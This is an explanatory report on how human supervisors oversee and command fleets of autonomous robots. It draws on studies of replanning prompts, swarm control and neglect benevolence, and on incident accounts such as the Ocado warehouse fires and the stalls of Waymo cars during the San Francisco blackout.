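In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial that set the time between prompts. The dial ran from 1 to 360 seconds and could also turn the prompts off. Everyone had used the simulation before. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

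People used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but they usually stayed close to the starting value. The median setting over a session was 30 seconds when the dial started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and about 93 when it started at 120. Sessions that started at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the worst tracking. The number of hostile targets destroyed was highest in sessions that started at 45 seconds.

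Workload no longer differed between the three starting values, which suggests that people used the dial to keep it steady. The dial did not improve performance overall. The average time between the re-plans people made did not depend on the starting value either. The frequent prompts may therefore have caused some of the harm by interrupting people, although the experiment did not separate the two effects.

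In an earlier report on adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) found that more re-planning led to more targets destroyed but worse tracking. The value of frequent re-planning therefore depends partly on which goal matters most.

A site that offers such a setting should choose the default carefully, since many supervisors will not change it. The example supervisor has 15 minutes an hour left after handling exceptions. If each review takes 15 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds would take up 30 minutes an hour, and prompts every 45 seconds would take up 20. Prompts every 120 seconds would take up seven and a half minutes, which fits but uses half the time available for watching the fleet.

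### Approval, veto, notice and free re-planning

Requiring approval is one way to involve a supervisor. Another is a veto period, where the robots announce a change and go ahead unless the supervisor objects in time. The robots can also act first and report afterwards, or change plans freely within set bounds.

| Arrangement | What happens if the supervisor does nothing | What the supervisor can still change | Possible use |
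|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The old plan stays in force | Everything, since no robot has acted | Moving ten robots from one lorry's orders to another's |
| Veto period | The change takes effect when the period ends | Everything until then, and afterwards only the steps not yet carried out | Sending robots to charge before a busy hour |
| Notice afterwards | The change stands | Later steps, such as who delivers a bin that no robot has collected | A robot giving up an order because of its own fault |
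| Free re-planning within bounds | The robots keep changing plans | The bounds, and any order the supervisor reserves for one robot | Routine swaps between healthy robots |

Requiring approval gives the supervisor the most control over each change, but it causes delays when the supervisor is busy. If one order in ten is reassigned, the example warehouse has 100 reassignments an hour. Approving them at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes of every hour, and robots would stand idle or drive to the wrong place while they waited for a decision. The MIT design avoided part of this problem by requiring approval for the list of tasks but letting the vehicles swap tasks without it. The vehicles could also continue with the last approved plan if they lost contact with the operator.

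A veto period works only if someone reads the announcement in time. Suppose announcements join the example supervisor's ordinary queue, where the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With a 30-second veto period, about seven changes in ten would take effect before the supervisor reached them. The period would have to last about 12 minutes for the supervisor to reach nine in ten, and longer still if we count the work that the announcements add. Few orders can wait that long, so a veto suits changes that the fleet can plan well ahead. The log should record an unanswered announcement as "no response", not as consent.

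The longer a supervisor takes to act on a reassignment notice, the harder the change is to undo. If robot 41 takes an order from robot 17 at 10:14 and picks up the bin at 10:15, a supervisor who reads the notice at 10:18 can reverse the change only by sending the bin on another trip. Even if the supervisor returns the order to robot 17, the next auction can give it to robot 41 again, so the supervisor needs a way to reserve the order for one robot. HECTOR offers a similar control for missions, letting an operator lock robots to a mission or bar them from it.

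Notices are most useful for finding causes. The software could group the 100 reassignments an hour by reason and list separately the ones where a robot gave up work because of its own condition. B's worn wheel would then appear as a short line on the screen without delaying any bins.

When robots can re-plan freely, the supervisor is responsible for the rules instead of individual changes. A site might forbid robots to pass on an order after picking up the bin, or limit how often an order may be reassigned. In a decentralised fleet, each robot must be able to check the rule itself. Each order can carry a count of its earlier reassignments, which any robot can read. A limit of 50 reassignments an hour across the whole fleet is much harder to enforce because no robot sees them all.

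HECTOR mostly puts new plans into effect without waiting for approval, and the operator then changes what they dislike. Wang and colleagues mention operators approving teams, but none of the four kinds of request they define includes an approval step. In one simulation, the operator raised one task's priority while assigning ten robots of one type to another task, which left too few of that type for the first. The system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which instruction to follow.

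### Preventing needless changes

Robots that swap tasks for every small advantage are hard to follow and may gain nothing. Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner will count a plan that is 1 per cent better as an improvement, although its users may find the old plan just as good. In normal use, the MIT software prompts the operator only when a new plan's predicted score is at least 10 per cent higher.

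A minimum gain also protects against errors in the robots' estimates. Suppose two robots would each take 30 seconds to do a task, and each estimate has a typical error of 2 seconds. If any advantage is enough to trigger a swap, the robot that does not hold the task will appear faster in half the comparisons. It will appear at least 10 per cent faster in about one comparison in seven, and at least 20 per cent faster in about one in 60. A 20 per cent rule would stop nearly all pointless swaps in this case. It would still let A take the bin from B after the wheel wore out, since A is then a third faster.

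The rule should allow for the cost of the change as well:

reassign if time saved > minimum gain + time lost by switching

If robot A could finish an order 8 seconds sooner than robot B, but B has already entered a narrow aisle and needs 12 seconds to back out, the order should stay with B.

Requiring a minimum improvement in the whole fleet's plan would work badly in a large warehouse. In a fleet of 60, each robot does less than 2 per cent of the work, so putting one idle robot back to work could never meet a 10 per cent threshold. The threshold should apply to each order or small group of orders. It should not apply when a robot has failed or an aisle has closed, because the old plan is no longer possible.

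Batching also limits changes by collecting several tasks and planning them together. HECTOR assigns up to six tasks in each round. It plans again when teams have finished more than half of them, when a mission arrives or changes, or when a team reports that it cannot continue. Automatic re-planning does not change running tasks, so robots are not reassigned partway through a job.

Wang and colleagues compared this with planning one task per team and with planning every known task at once, in their 80-robot simulations.

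| Planning method | Average response time | Longest planning time |
|---|---|---|
| One task per team | 115.6 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| Six tasks at a time | 34.6 seconds | 0.76 seconds |
| All known tasks | 77.1 seconds | 415.8 seconds |

Planning too little at a time produced poor schedules, while planning everything took so long that the situation could change before the plan was ready. When the system waited for six finished tasks instead of two before planning again, total planning time fell from 9.3 to 3.5 seconds, but response time rose by about 40 per cent. These results cover only the software, since Wang and colleagues report no participants and no measure of the operator's workload.

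If the example warehouse collected new orders for 30 seconds before each auction, a batch would contain about eight orders and each would wait 15 seconds longer on average. The supervisor would get one set of changes every half minute instead of continual changes. Urgent orders could skip the batch.

Robots can also take on new orders without reallocating all their existing tasks. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, extends the consensus-based bundle algorithm to do this quickly. When robots keep most of their tasks, the supervisor has fewer changes to follow, but the fleet may miss a better overall plan.

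### Letting the supervisor adjust goals and bids

A supervisor who dislikes a plan may want to change the planner's goals. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this with 30 people and the same kind of four-vehicle simulation. The planner had five possible goals: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group worked with fixed goals, another could choose one goal at a time, and a third could choose any combination.

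The three groups did not differ significantly in mission performance. People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could choose only one. They were also better than the fixed-goal group at correcting target labels when new information arrived, and they rated their own performance and confidence highest. Being able to set goals may therefore help people understand what the fleet is doing, even if it does not make the fleet faster.

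Operators could only switch each goal on or off, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to where it started, as they did with the dial. A goal that was on had a weight of 1 in the planner's score, and most goals that were off kept a weight of 0.05. But the weight for destroying hostile targets fell to zero when the operator switched that goal off, so that the planner could not schedule an attack without permission.

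A warehouse needs the same distinction between preferences and prohibitions. "Put the 4 pm lorry first" can be a weighted preference, because a large enough saving elsewhere may justify an exception. "Keep out of aisle 12" must be a fixed rule, because if it were only a heavy penalty, an urgent enough order could outweigh it and send a robot towards a technician working there.

The supervisor can make a narrower change by altering particular bids. In Guillet and colleagues' method, an operator can bid on a robot's behalf, and the operator's bid replaces the robot's own because it has a higher priority. Their example is a delivery to an unstable building, where a heavy ground robot bids 10 and two drones bid 6 and 8. The operator multiplies the drones' bids by ten, to 60 and 80, which rules out the ground robot without choosing between the drones. The second drone then wins. A warehouse supervisor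 could similarly lower B's bids until a technician has looked at its wheel.

Guillet and colleagues tested the method in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. A program acted as the operator and had advance information about some of the follow-up jobs that robots would discover on arrival. When it intervened on every task, delays to follow-up jobs fell by at least two-thirds, and total delay fell by up to 30 per cent in most scenarios. In the most uneven scenario, where one robot had the skill for nearly all the follow-up jobs, total delay was 17 per cent lower on average without any intervention. The operator's information was correct, but acting on it left the other robots with too little to do.

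If a robot loses contact with the operator, the last altered bid stays in force because robots lack the priority to replace it. This is useful when the change keeps a heavy robot away from a weak building, but a nuisance when a technician has repaired robot B and other robots still use the lowered bids. Each altered bid should therefore have an expiry time, unless it protects people, in which case it should last until someone confirms that the danger has passed.

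## Giving the supervisor commands that the fleet will carry out

Lowering robot B's bids keeps work away from it only if the other robots receive the change and act on it. Every command depends on the other robots in this way, and a command to one robot usually also changes what its neighbours do.

### From one robot to sixty

The smallest command a supervisor can give is an answer to one robot's question. Suppose robot 23 stops in aisle 12 and asks whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or a flattened carton. The supervisor answers "shadow" and robot 23 drives on, with no effect on the other robots. But robots collect about 50 orders an hour from that aisle, and each robot may stop to ask the same question. Sharing the answer with the whole fleet saves the supervisor from answering it repeatedly, but if the answer is wrong, robot after robot will drive over a carton. A shared answer should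 therefore apply only to that spot and expire after a few minutes.

What happens to a robot's work when a supervisor takes over depends on whether its order is paused or cancelled. In the VDA 5050 message format, a pause leaves the order unchanged and waiting with the robot, while a cancellation ends it. After a cancellation, a robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may first drive on to the next feasible point. Either kind finishes any action it cannot interrupt before reporting the cancellation as complete.

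A robot is ready for new orders as soon as its current one is cancelled. If a supervisor cancels B's order so that a technician can inspect its wheel, B may drive off on another order unless the supervisor also takes it out of automatic operation. Cancelling can also fail when robots swap work, because a cancellation that names an order is rejected with a warning if the robot no longer has that order. If robot 41 has just taken order 4418 from robot 17, cancelling 4418 on robot 17 doesn't stop robot 41 from carrying it out. To withdraw an order, the supervisor needs a command that applies to whichever robot holds it.

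Once a robot gives up its orders, the other robots bid for them, except for any order whose bin the first robot is already carrying. That bin stays where it is until someone moves the bin or the robot.

Closing a zone affects every robot with a task there. According to The Robot Report, version 3.0 of VDA 5050 added zones for robots that plan their own routes, including restricted areas, one-way routes and areas that a robot may enter only with the control system's permission. The supervisor must also decide what happens to robots already inside. Ordering them out could send one past the technician, and stopping them could block the technician's way out, so "no entry", "leave" and "stop where you are" should be separate commands.

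The closure can also create a worse jam in the next aisle. Suppose 200 robots an hour use aisle 12 as a shortcut, while aisle 11 carries 500 an hour and can carry 600. If all the diverted robots choose aisle 11, its queue grows by 100 an hour and reaches about 17 robots after ten minutes, more than a quarter of the fleet. Each robot has picked the shortest open route, so none raises an exception. The screen should show an estimate of the extra traffic before the supervisor confirms a closure, but this step should not delay a closure that protects a person.

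A change of priorities can cause crowding in the same way. If the supervisor puts the 4 pm lorry first, 30 robots might reach its packing station within two minutes. A worker who empties three bins a minute will have emptied six by then, and the last of the other 24 robots will wait eight minutes. Those robots could have been carrying other orders. Limiting how many robots may serve the lorry at once would avoid most of this waiting.

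A command to stop the fleet causes problems if only some robots receive it. Suppose 55 robots stop and five do not. The five will treat the others as failed, take over their orders and drive around them. A stop command should therefore also suspend reassignment, and any robot that detects several neighbours halting at once should stop and request the reason. Where the robots halt also matters, because a stopped fleet can block fire exits, much as stalled robotaxis have blocked streets.

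### How a command spreads without a centre

In a fleet with a central controller, a command travels from the server to each robot. Without one, the supervisor's computer may reach only the nearest robots, which pass the command on to their neighbours. Suppose each robot relays messages every half second and the farthest robot is eight hops away:

delay = 8 × 0.5 seconds = 4 seconds

distance travelled = 4 seconds × 1.5 metres a second = 6 metres

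The last robot therefore drives six metres before it starts to brake. If each relay has a 2 per cent chance of failing, at least one of the eight will fail for about one command in seven, and a failure adds another half second or more. Confirmation has to return by the same route, so the supervisor cannot know that the farthest robot has obeyed until about eight seconds after giving the command.

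Messages may also arrive out of order. If the supervisor stops the fleet and restarts it a minute later, a robot that was out of range could receive "restart" from one neighbour and then the old "stop" from another. Numbering the commands lets robots ignore the older one. When two supervisors send conflicting commands, the robots need a fixed rule, and the safest is to keep a stop in force until someone authorised to lift it does so.

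A direct link to a server doesn't guarantee delivery either. VDA 5050 sends orders, immediate commands and zone rules, like status reports, without checking that they arrive, and VDA calls the procedure for cancelling an order unreliable for that reason. Even after a command arrives, it may take time to work. ANSCER's *Vehicles & Actions*, a robot supplier's technical guide, describes a command that pauses some or all robots and returns a list of those paused, but warns that a robot may keep moving after it receives the command. A screen should therefore show "sent", "received" and "stopped" as separate states, and use the robot's reported speed to determine when it has stopped.

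### A separate stop for emergencies

None of these messages is suitable for protecting a person from a moving robot. VDA says its format "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". A safety-rated stop uses separate equipment, designed and tested to halt the robot if the equipment itself develops a fault.

In one common design for stopping a fleet, a transmitter sends a signal continuously, and each robot stops by itself when the signal ends. If the signal repeats ten times a second and a robot brakes after missing three in a row, it begins to brake within about 0.3 seconds, after travelling 45 centimetres at 1.5 metres a second. No robot has to relay a command, and the fleet also stops if the transmitter breaks. However, interference or a dead spot can halt healthy robots, so a site with poor radio coverage will get many needless stops, and staff may be tempted to disable the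 system.

The supervisor needs both an ordinary pause and a safety-rated stop. The pause lets robots put down loads and clear junctions first, which makes restarting easier. The safety-rated stop is for cases where someone could be injured in the extra seconds that takes. Staff on the floor also need a button for the safety-rated stop, because they may see the danger before anyone at a desk does.

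### Robots that cannot hear

A robot that has lost contact is the hardest to command. Under VDA 5050, fleet control cannot take back a stretch of route it has released, so the length of each release limits how far a robot can drive after losing contact. If fleet control releases 30 metres at a time, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second can keep driving for 20 seconds. A decentralised fleet may have no such limit, so a robot could finish a whole order in an aisle that the supervisor closed minutes earlier.

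Expiring permits solve much of this problem. Suppose a radio beacon at an aisle's entrance issues permits that last 30 seconds, and a robot may enter only with a valid one. To close the aisle, the supervisor tells the beacon to stop issuing permits. After 30 seconds, every permit has expired, so robots stay out even if they never heard about the closure. The technician must still wait those 30 seconds and check that the aisle is empty, but nobody has to prove that all 60 robots received a message.

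Robots can also extend the network. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) describes a method in which some robots act as relays between people moving around a site that has no wider network. One person can use this chain to ask another for more robots, and if the other agrees, the robots travel along it to join the new team. In simulation, the method worked with up to six people and 144 robots. In a study with 52 participants, exchanging robots reduced the swarm's energy use but slightly increased people's workload. A warehouse could similarly park an idle robot at the edge of a dead spot as a relay, but it would lose the work that robot would have done.

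### Letting people into the robot area

The technician in aisle 12 depends on somebody setting up the closure correctly. Brad Porter of Amazon Robotics told TechCrunch that Amazon's workers similarly used to mark out the grid cells where they would be working, so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. Amazon then introduced the Robotic Tech Vest, a belt and braces with electronics that robots can detect from farther away. The vest removed the need to mark out cells and works alongside the robots' own obstacle detection.

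Gregory Moss, whom Amazon quotes, is one of 25 to 30 people on a shift at a Californian site who wear the vest. To fetch a fallen item, Moss activates an "access path" on the vest and walks onto the floor. Robots slow down or change route to avoid the area, and stop if they get too close. The purpose is partly commercial, according to Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans* (2019), because work can continue around the person instead of the whole operation shutting down for a quick fix.

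A vest protects its wearer wherever they go, so a mistake about which cells to mark for Moss no longer matters. A closed zone protects only what is inside it, but that includes a colleague who forgot to put on a vest or a ladder left in the aisle. Amazon gives no figures on how often a vest fails or a robot misses one. For a long repair, a site has good reason to use both and to show every active vest on the supervisor's map, so that nobody reopens an aisle with a person in it.

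### When a second command comes too soon

People who see no response to a command tend to repeat or change it. In some swarms this worsens the result, because the robots have not yet settled after the previous command. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when delaying a command improves the result. The fan-out formula assumes the opposite, that a robot's performance declines the longer a person leaves it alone.

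A simple case shows how waiting can save time:

total time = time before the command + time to settle after it

Suppose a row of robots is heading for a wall 10 metres away, and its speed in metres a second is always a tenth of the distance left. The supervisor wants the row to stop 4 metres from the wall. If the supervisor sends the command at once, the robots slow down as they approach the new line and take about 41 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If the supervisor waits 9.2 seconds, the robots reach the line at the higher speed they had while heading for the wall, and the command holds them there. If the supervisor waits 20 seconds, the robots are already well past the line, and the total rises to about 53 seconds, which is longer than if the command had been sent at once.

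*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defined the idea, proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to give a command. The row of robots above is also a linear system, and its best moment is easy to calculate. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best timing without calculating it, and that a display of how close the robots are to agreement can help.

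*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports the main experiment with a moving swarm. Twenty-one people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on spacing rules. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its direction with those of its neighbours, but the errors returned whenever a participant gave a new heading.

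Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per session | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (square metres a second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
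| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is calculated from the links between neighbouring robots. It is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the links hold the swarm together more firmly. With a delay, people waited to see the effect of each command, gave about a third fewer commands, and kept the swarm better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

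The evidence is indirect, because the people who waited also found fewer targets. The sessions with the predictive display are more persuasive, because people gave almost as few commands as with the plain delay, kept the swarm just as well connected, and found nearly as many targets as without a delay. The remaining difference in targets was not statistically significant, though with 21 people a modest difference could have gone undetected. Nobody tested the effect of telling people without a delay to wait.

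Warehouse robots know their positions and do not need to agree on a heading, so the experiment is of little use for predicting how they drive. It is more relevant to how they bid. A change of priorities starts a new round of bids, and if messages need four seconds to cross the fleet, the robots may take several times that long to agree. A supervisor who sees no change after five seconds and adjusts the priorities again restarts the process. The software could show how many robots have settled on the new plan and delay further changes until most have, but it must never delay a stop or a closure.

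### Goals, leaders and parameters

Walker's participants gave every robot the same heading, which works for a flock but not for robots with 60 different destinations. A supervisor can also steer a fleet by setting goals, driving a leader that the others follow, or adjusting the parameters of the robots' rules.

Goals suit a warehouse best, because an instruction such as "empty dock 3 by four o'clock" leaves the robots to work out which of them goes where. But the supervisor may not foresee how the robots will meet a goal, as with the crowd at the packing station.

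A person can move a group by commanding one robot, the leader, which is useful if only that robot is in radio range. But the leader's influence spreads slowly where robots average their headings. If a follower averages its own heading with those of the leader and four other robots, a 90-degree turn by the leader turns the follower by only 15 degrees in the first round. The group eventually adopts the new heading, provided it stays together and the leader does not drive out of range first. In a warehouse, this method could help bring a line of robots out of a radio dead spot, but it would be a poor way to direct them for a whole shift.

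Parameters change how robots behave everywhere at once. Walker's experiment used spacing rules of this kind, which moved robots apart when they were closer than 1.5 metres and moved them closer when they were more than 3 metres from their neighbours. People who applied the rules most often kept the swarm better connected, but its direction strayed further from the one they wanted. Those who applied them least got the robots to agree on a heading after 74 per cent of their heading commands, but covered less ground. The groups did not differ in the number of targets found. A warehouse has similar settings, such as the minimum distance between robots or the minimum gain before a swap. Their side effects are hard to predict, so the site's safety manager and supplier should set them, rather than a supervisor trying to clear a jam.

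### Commands in plain language

Amazon is moving towards letting any employee give robots goals aloud or in writing. Its Proteus robot moves carts of up to nearly 400 kilograms and works only in the dock areas of 25 US sites. In June 2026 the company presented a new version that can work across warehouse floors and takes instructions in ordinary language, as Davey reported for Reuters. Scott Dresser said that employees only have to name the job and that the robot sets its own priority, route and timing. Amazon said it was still piloting the robot in its labs and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

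Plain-language commands would spare employees from learning a programming interface, but they also let the robot decide how urgent each request is. Suppose a worker says "take these carts to door 4 first" while the supervisor has put door 7's lorry ahead of everything else. "First" could mean before the worker's other carts or before all other work. The robot should state its interpretation before it moves, as in "three carts to door 4, after the door 7 orders", and the supervisor's screen should show who made the request. Both the language model and a simple detector should recognise a spoken "stop", and a physical stop button should work without either. Amazon has published no figures on how often the new Proteus misunderstands people.

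### Two fires at Ocado

Fires in two of Ocado's British warehouses tested people's ability to intervene, and they show how detection, authority and confirmation can fail even where a command exists. Ocado coordinates its robots centrally, so the fires do not show how well a command relayed from robot to robot would work.

The Andover warehouse had more than 500 robots on top of two storage grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. The grids were not designed for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the night of 5 February 2019, partly from Ocado's camera footage. At 01:41 an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. The air-sampling system that should have given early warning did not detect it. An engineer saw the fire at 02:15, and staff tried to put it out without calling the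 fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26.

Staff then turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the emergency number, about an hour after the fire started. The next day, Ocado Group told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and had spread overnight. It burned for four days, destroyed the building and cost the company £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019).

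Accounts differ on whether the robots stopped. According to IFSEC Insider, The Times quoted an unnamed firefighter who said robots were still moving across the grid when crews went in. Ocado maintained that a safety system immobilised them as soon as the fire alarm went off, and the fire service was unaware of the firefighter's claim. Even on Ocado's account, the stop depended on an alarm, and the detection system had already failed to detect the fire for 34 minutes. A log of when each robot received the stop command and when it stopped moving could have settled the dispute.

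Supervisors can learn more from the sprinklers. Staff could switch them off on their own belief that the danger had passed, and they were wrong. The rule for aisle 12 applies even more strongly here. Anyone should be able to start a protective measure on suspicion, but ending it should require confirmation, in this case from the fire service. The engineer who saw the flames also needed a clear instruction to call for help before fighting them. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building, given the delay and the growth of the fire.

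The plastic lid of an Ocado robot caught fire at Andover. Ocado later removed the lids from its robots, added local smoke detectors and planned heat sensors for the grid that stores goods at room temperature, according to Euronews (2019).

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) says the brigade was called at 12:42 and about 800 staff had left before crews arrived. About 100 firefighters took until 02:17 the next morning to bring the fire under control because it was deep inside the building. Nobody was hurt. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says the sprinklers worked, the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, and robots were filling orders there again the following week.

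Ocado credits measures it took after its 2019 review, and the contrast with Andover is sharp. But the Erith fire broke out around midday in a full building, where people were likely to notice it sooner than at two in the morning. The company's statement also leaves out how the three robots came to collide, how long the fire burned before anyone noticed, and when the other robots stopped.

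## Preparing for many robots needing help at once

When many robots stop at once, exceptions can arrive faster than a supervisor can respond, even if the supervisor has every necessary command. Staffing plans based on hourly averages barely account for such surges.

### How 20 minutes becomes two hours

The robots in the example warehouse normally raise 30 exceptions an hour, and one supervisor can clear 40. Suppose a leaking pipe wets the floor at a busy crossing, and the rate triples to 90 an hour for 20 minutes. The robots raise 30 exceptions in that time and the supervisor clears about 13, so about 17 robots are still waiting when someone dries the floor:

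backlog = (90 − 40) × 20 / 60 = 16.7 robots

The rate then returns to normal, but the supervisor can reduce the backlog by only ten robots an hour:

time to clear the backlog = 16.7 / (40 − 30) = 1.67 hours, or 100 minutes

If the supervisor handles requests in the order they arrive, the last robot to stop during the surge waits about 25 minutes. The fleet loses nearly 17 robot-hours of work.

The shift report would show little of this. The surge adds 20 exceptions to the usual 240, which raises the hourly average from 30 to 32.5 and the supervisor's utilisation from 75 to 81 per cent. With those figures, the standard queue formula gives an average wait of six and a half minutes.

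The surge calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that the queue starts empty, exceptions arrive steadily and the fleet keeps raising them at the full rate. Stopped robots raise no new requests, and accounting for this reduces the backlog to about 13 robots and the recovery time to about an hour. Both figures could be higher, however, because stopped robots block healthy ones and a supervisor with a dozen robots waiting may need more than 90 seconds to understand each robot's problem.

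Reassigning orders can also enlarge a surge. When robot 12 stops on the wet patch, its order may pass to robot 20, which takes the same route and stops beside it. A site can limit this by requiring a person to look at any order that two robots have stopped while handling before a third robot takes it.

### The San Francisco outage

Robotaxis provide a well-documented example of a surge in requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in the early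 days of its service. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

The times below come from two documents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission: Waymo's answers (2026) and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars meet the first dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
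| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine's route, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
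| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets. Likewise, a warehouse that stops releasing orders during a surge will still have every stranded robot on its floor.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One car could stop several times, so some accounts are wrong to describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that the cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops.

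People had to collect the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson gave a total of 64, two of them by first responders. The city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

The length of the stops is largely unknown. Waymo did not tell the regulator how long they lasted or how many confirmation requests there were, and said only that answers took longer than usual. SFCTA reports that at a hearing on 2 March 2026 the company declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The two-minute threshold therefore does not distinguish a car that paused for 130 seconds from one that blocked a junction for an hour.

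According to the city's records, one public transport vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes behind a stationary Waymo car. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

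### What the company and the city dispute

Waymo argues that an exceptional power cut caused most of the gridlock and that its cars handled the great majority of dark signals correctly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports the company saying that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules, but at the March hearing it apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures.

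SFMTA concedes that it cannot tell from its records which effects came from the power cut and which from the cars, and that most of the extra emergency calls that day did not involve driverless vehicles. But it identified 42 separate incidents with such vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that staff were too busy to record many others. Its main concern is what a much larger fleet would do in a much larger emergency, such as an earthquake.

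Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This fits the timeline. The cars asked for help when unsure, as their rule required, but the company had allowed more cars to ask at once than its staff could answer.

A shortage of operators may not fully explain the delays. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED. If all 70 had been on duty, all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the operators could have answered every request in about six minutes. The actual backlog lasted much longer. Fewer operators may have been working, they had other cities to serve, and each car could ask again at the next dark signal. The way Waymo managed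 its queue may also have made the delays worse.

### When stopped vehicles block one another

Soon after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised that last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He had seen robotaxi companies with poor systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests for help, and argued that such systems could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a lack of staff. He presented this as speculation about Waymo's case.

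Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Operators may have to free particular cars first, or several together, to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

In a warehouse, answering requests in order of arrival can waste a supervisor's time when one robot is blocking another. For example, robot 30 asks at 10:00 for permission to leave an aisle, and robot 44 asks for help at 10:06 while standing across the exit. A supervisor who answers robot 30 first tells it to go, but it cannot move. Its permission expires and it asks again, so the supervisor has spent 90 seconds on the first answer without freeing either robot.

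Repeated requests can turn a busy period into a permanent backlog:

requests to answer = original requests / (1 − share of answers that fail)

If one in four of the supervisor's answers fails in the example warehouse and the robots ask again, 30 original exceptions an hour become 40 requests an hour (30 / 0.75). The supervisor can handle only 40 an hour, so a backlog left by a surge would never shrink, even after the cause of the surge was gone. Software that traces which robot is holding up the others would put robot 44 first.

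### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about dark traffic signals. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask less often. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that when cars meet dark lights in such a region, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

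The company told the March hearing that it had also given hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking operational problems. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers, and it would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. From 1 July 2026, California law requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

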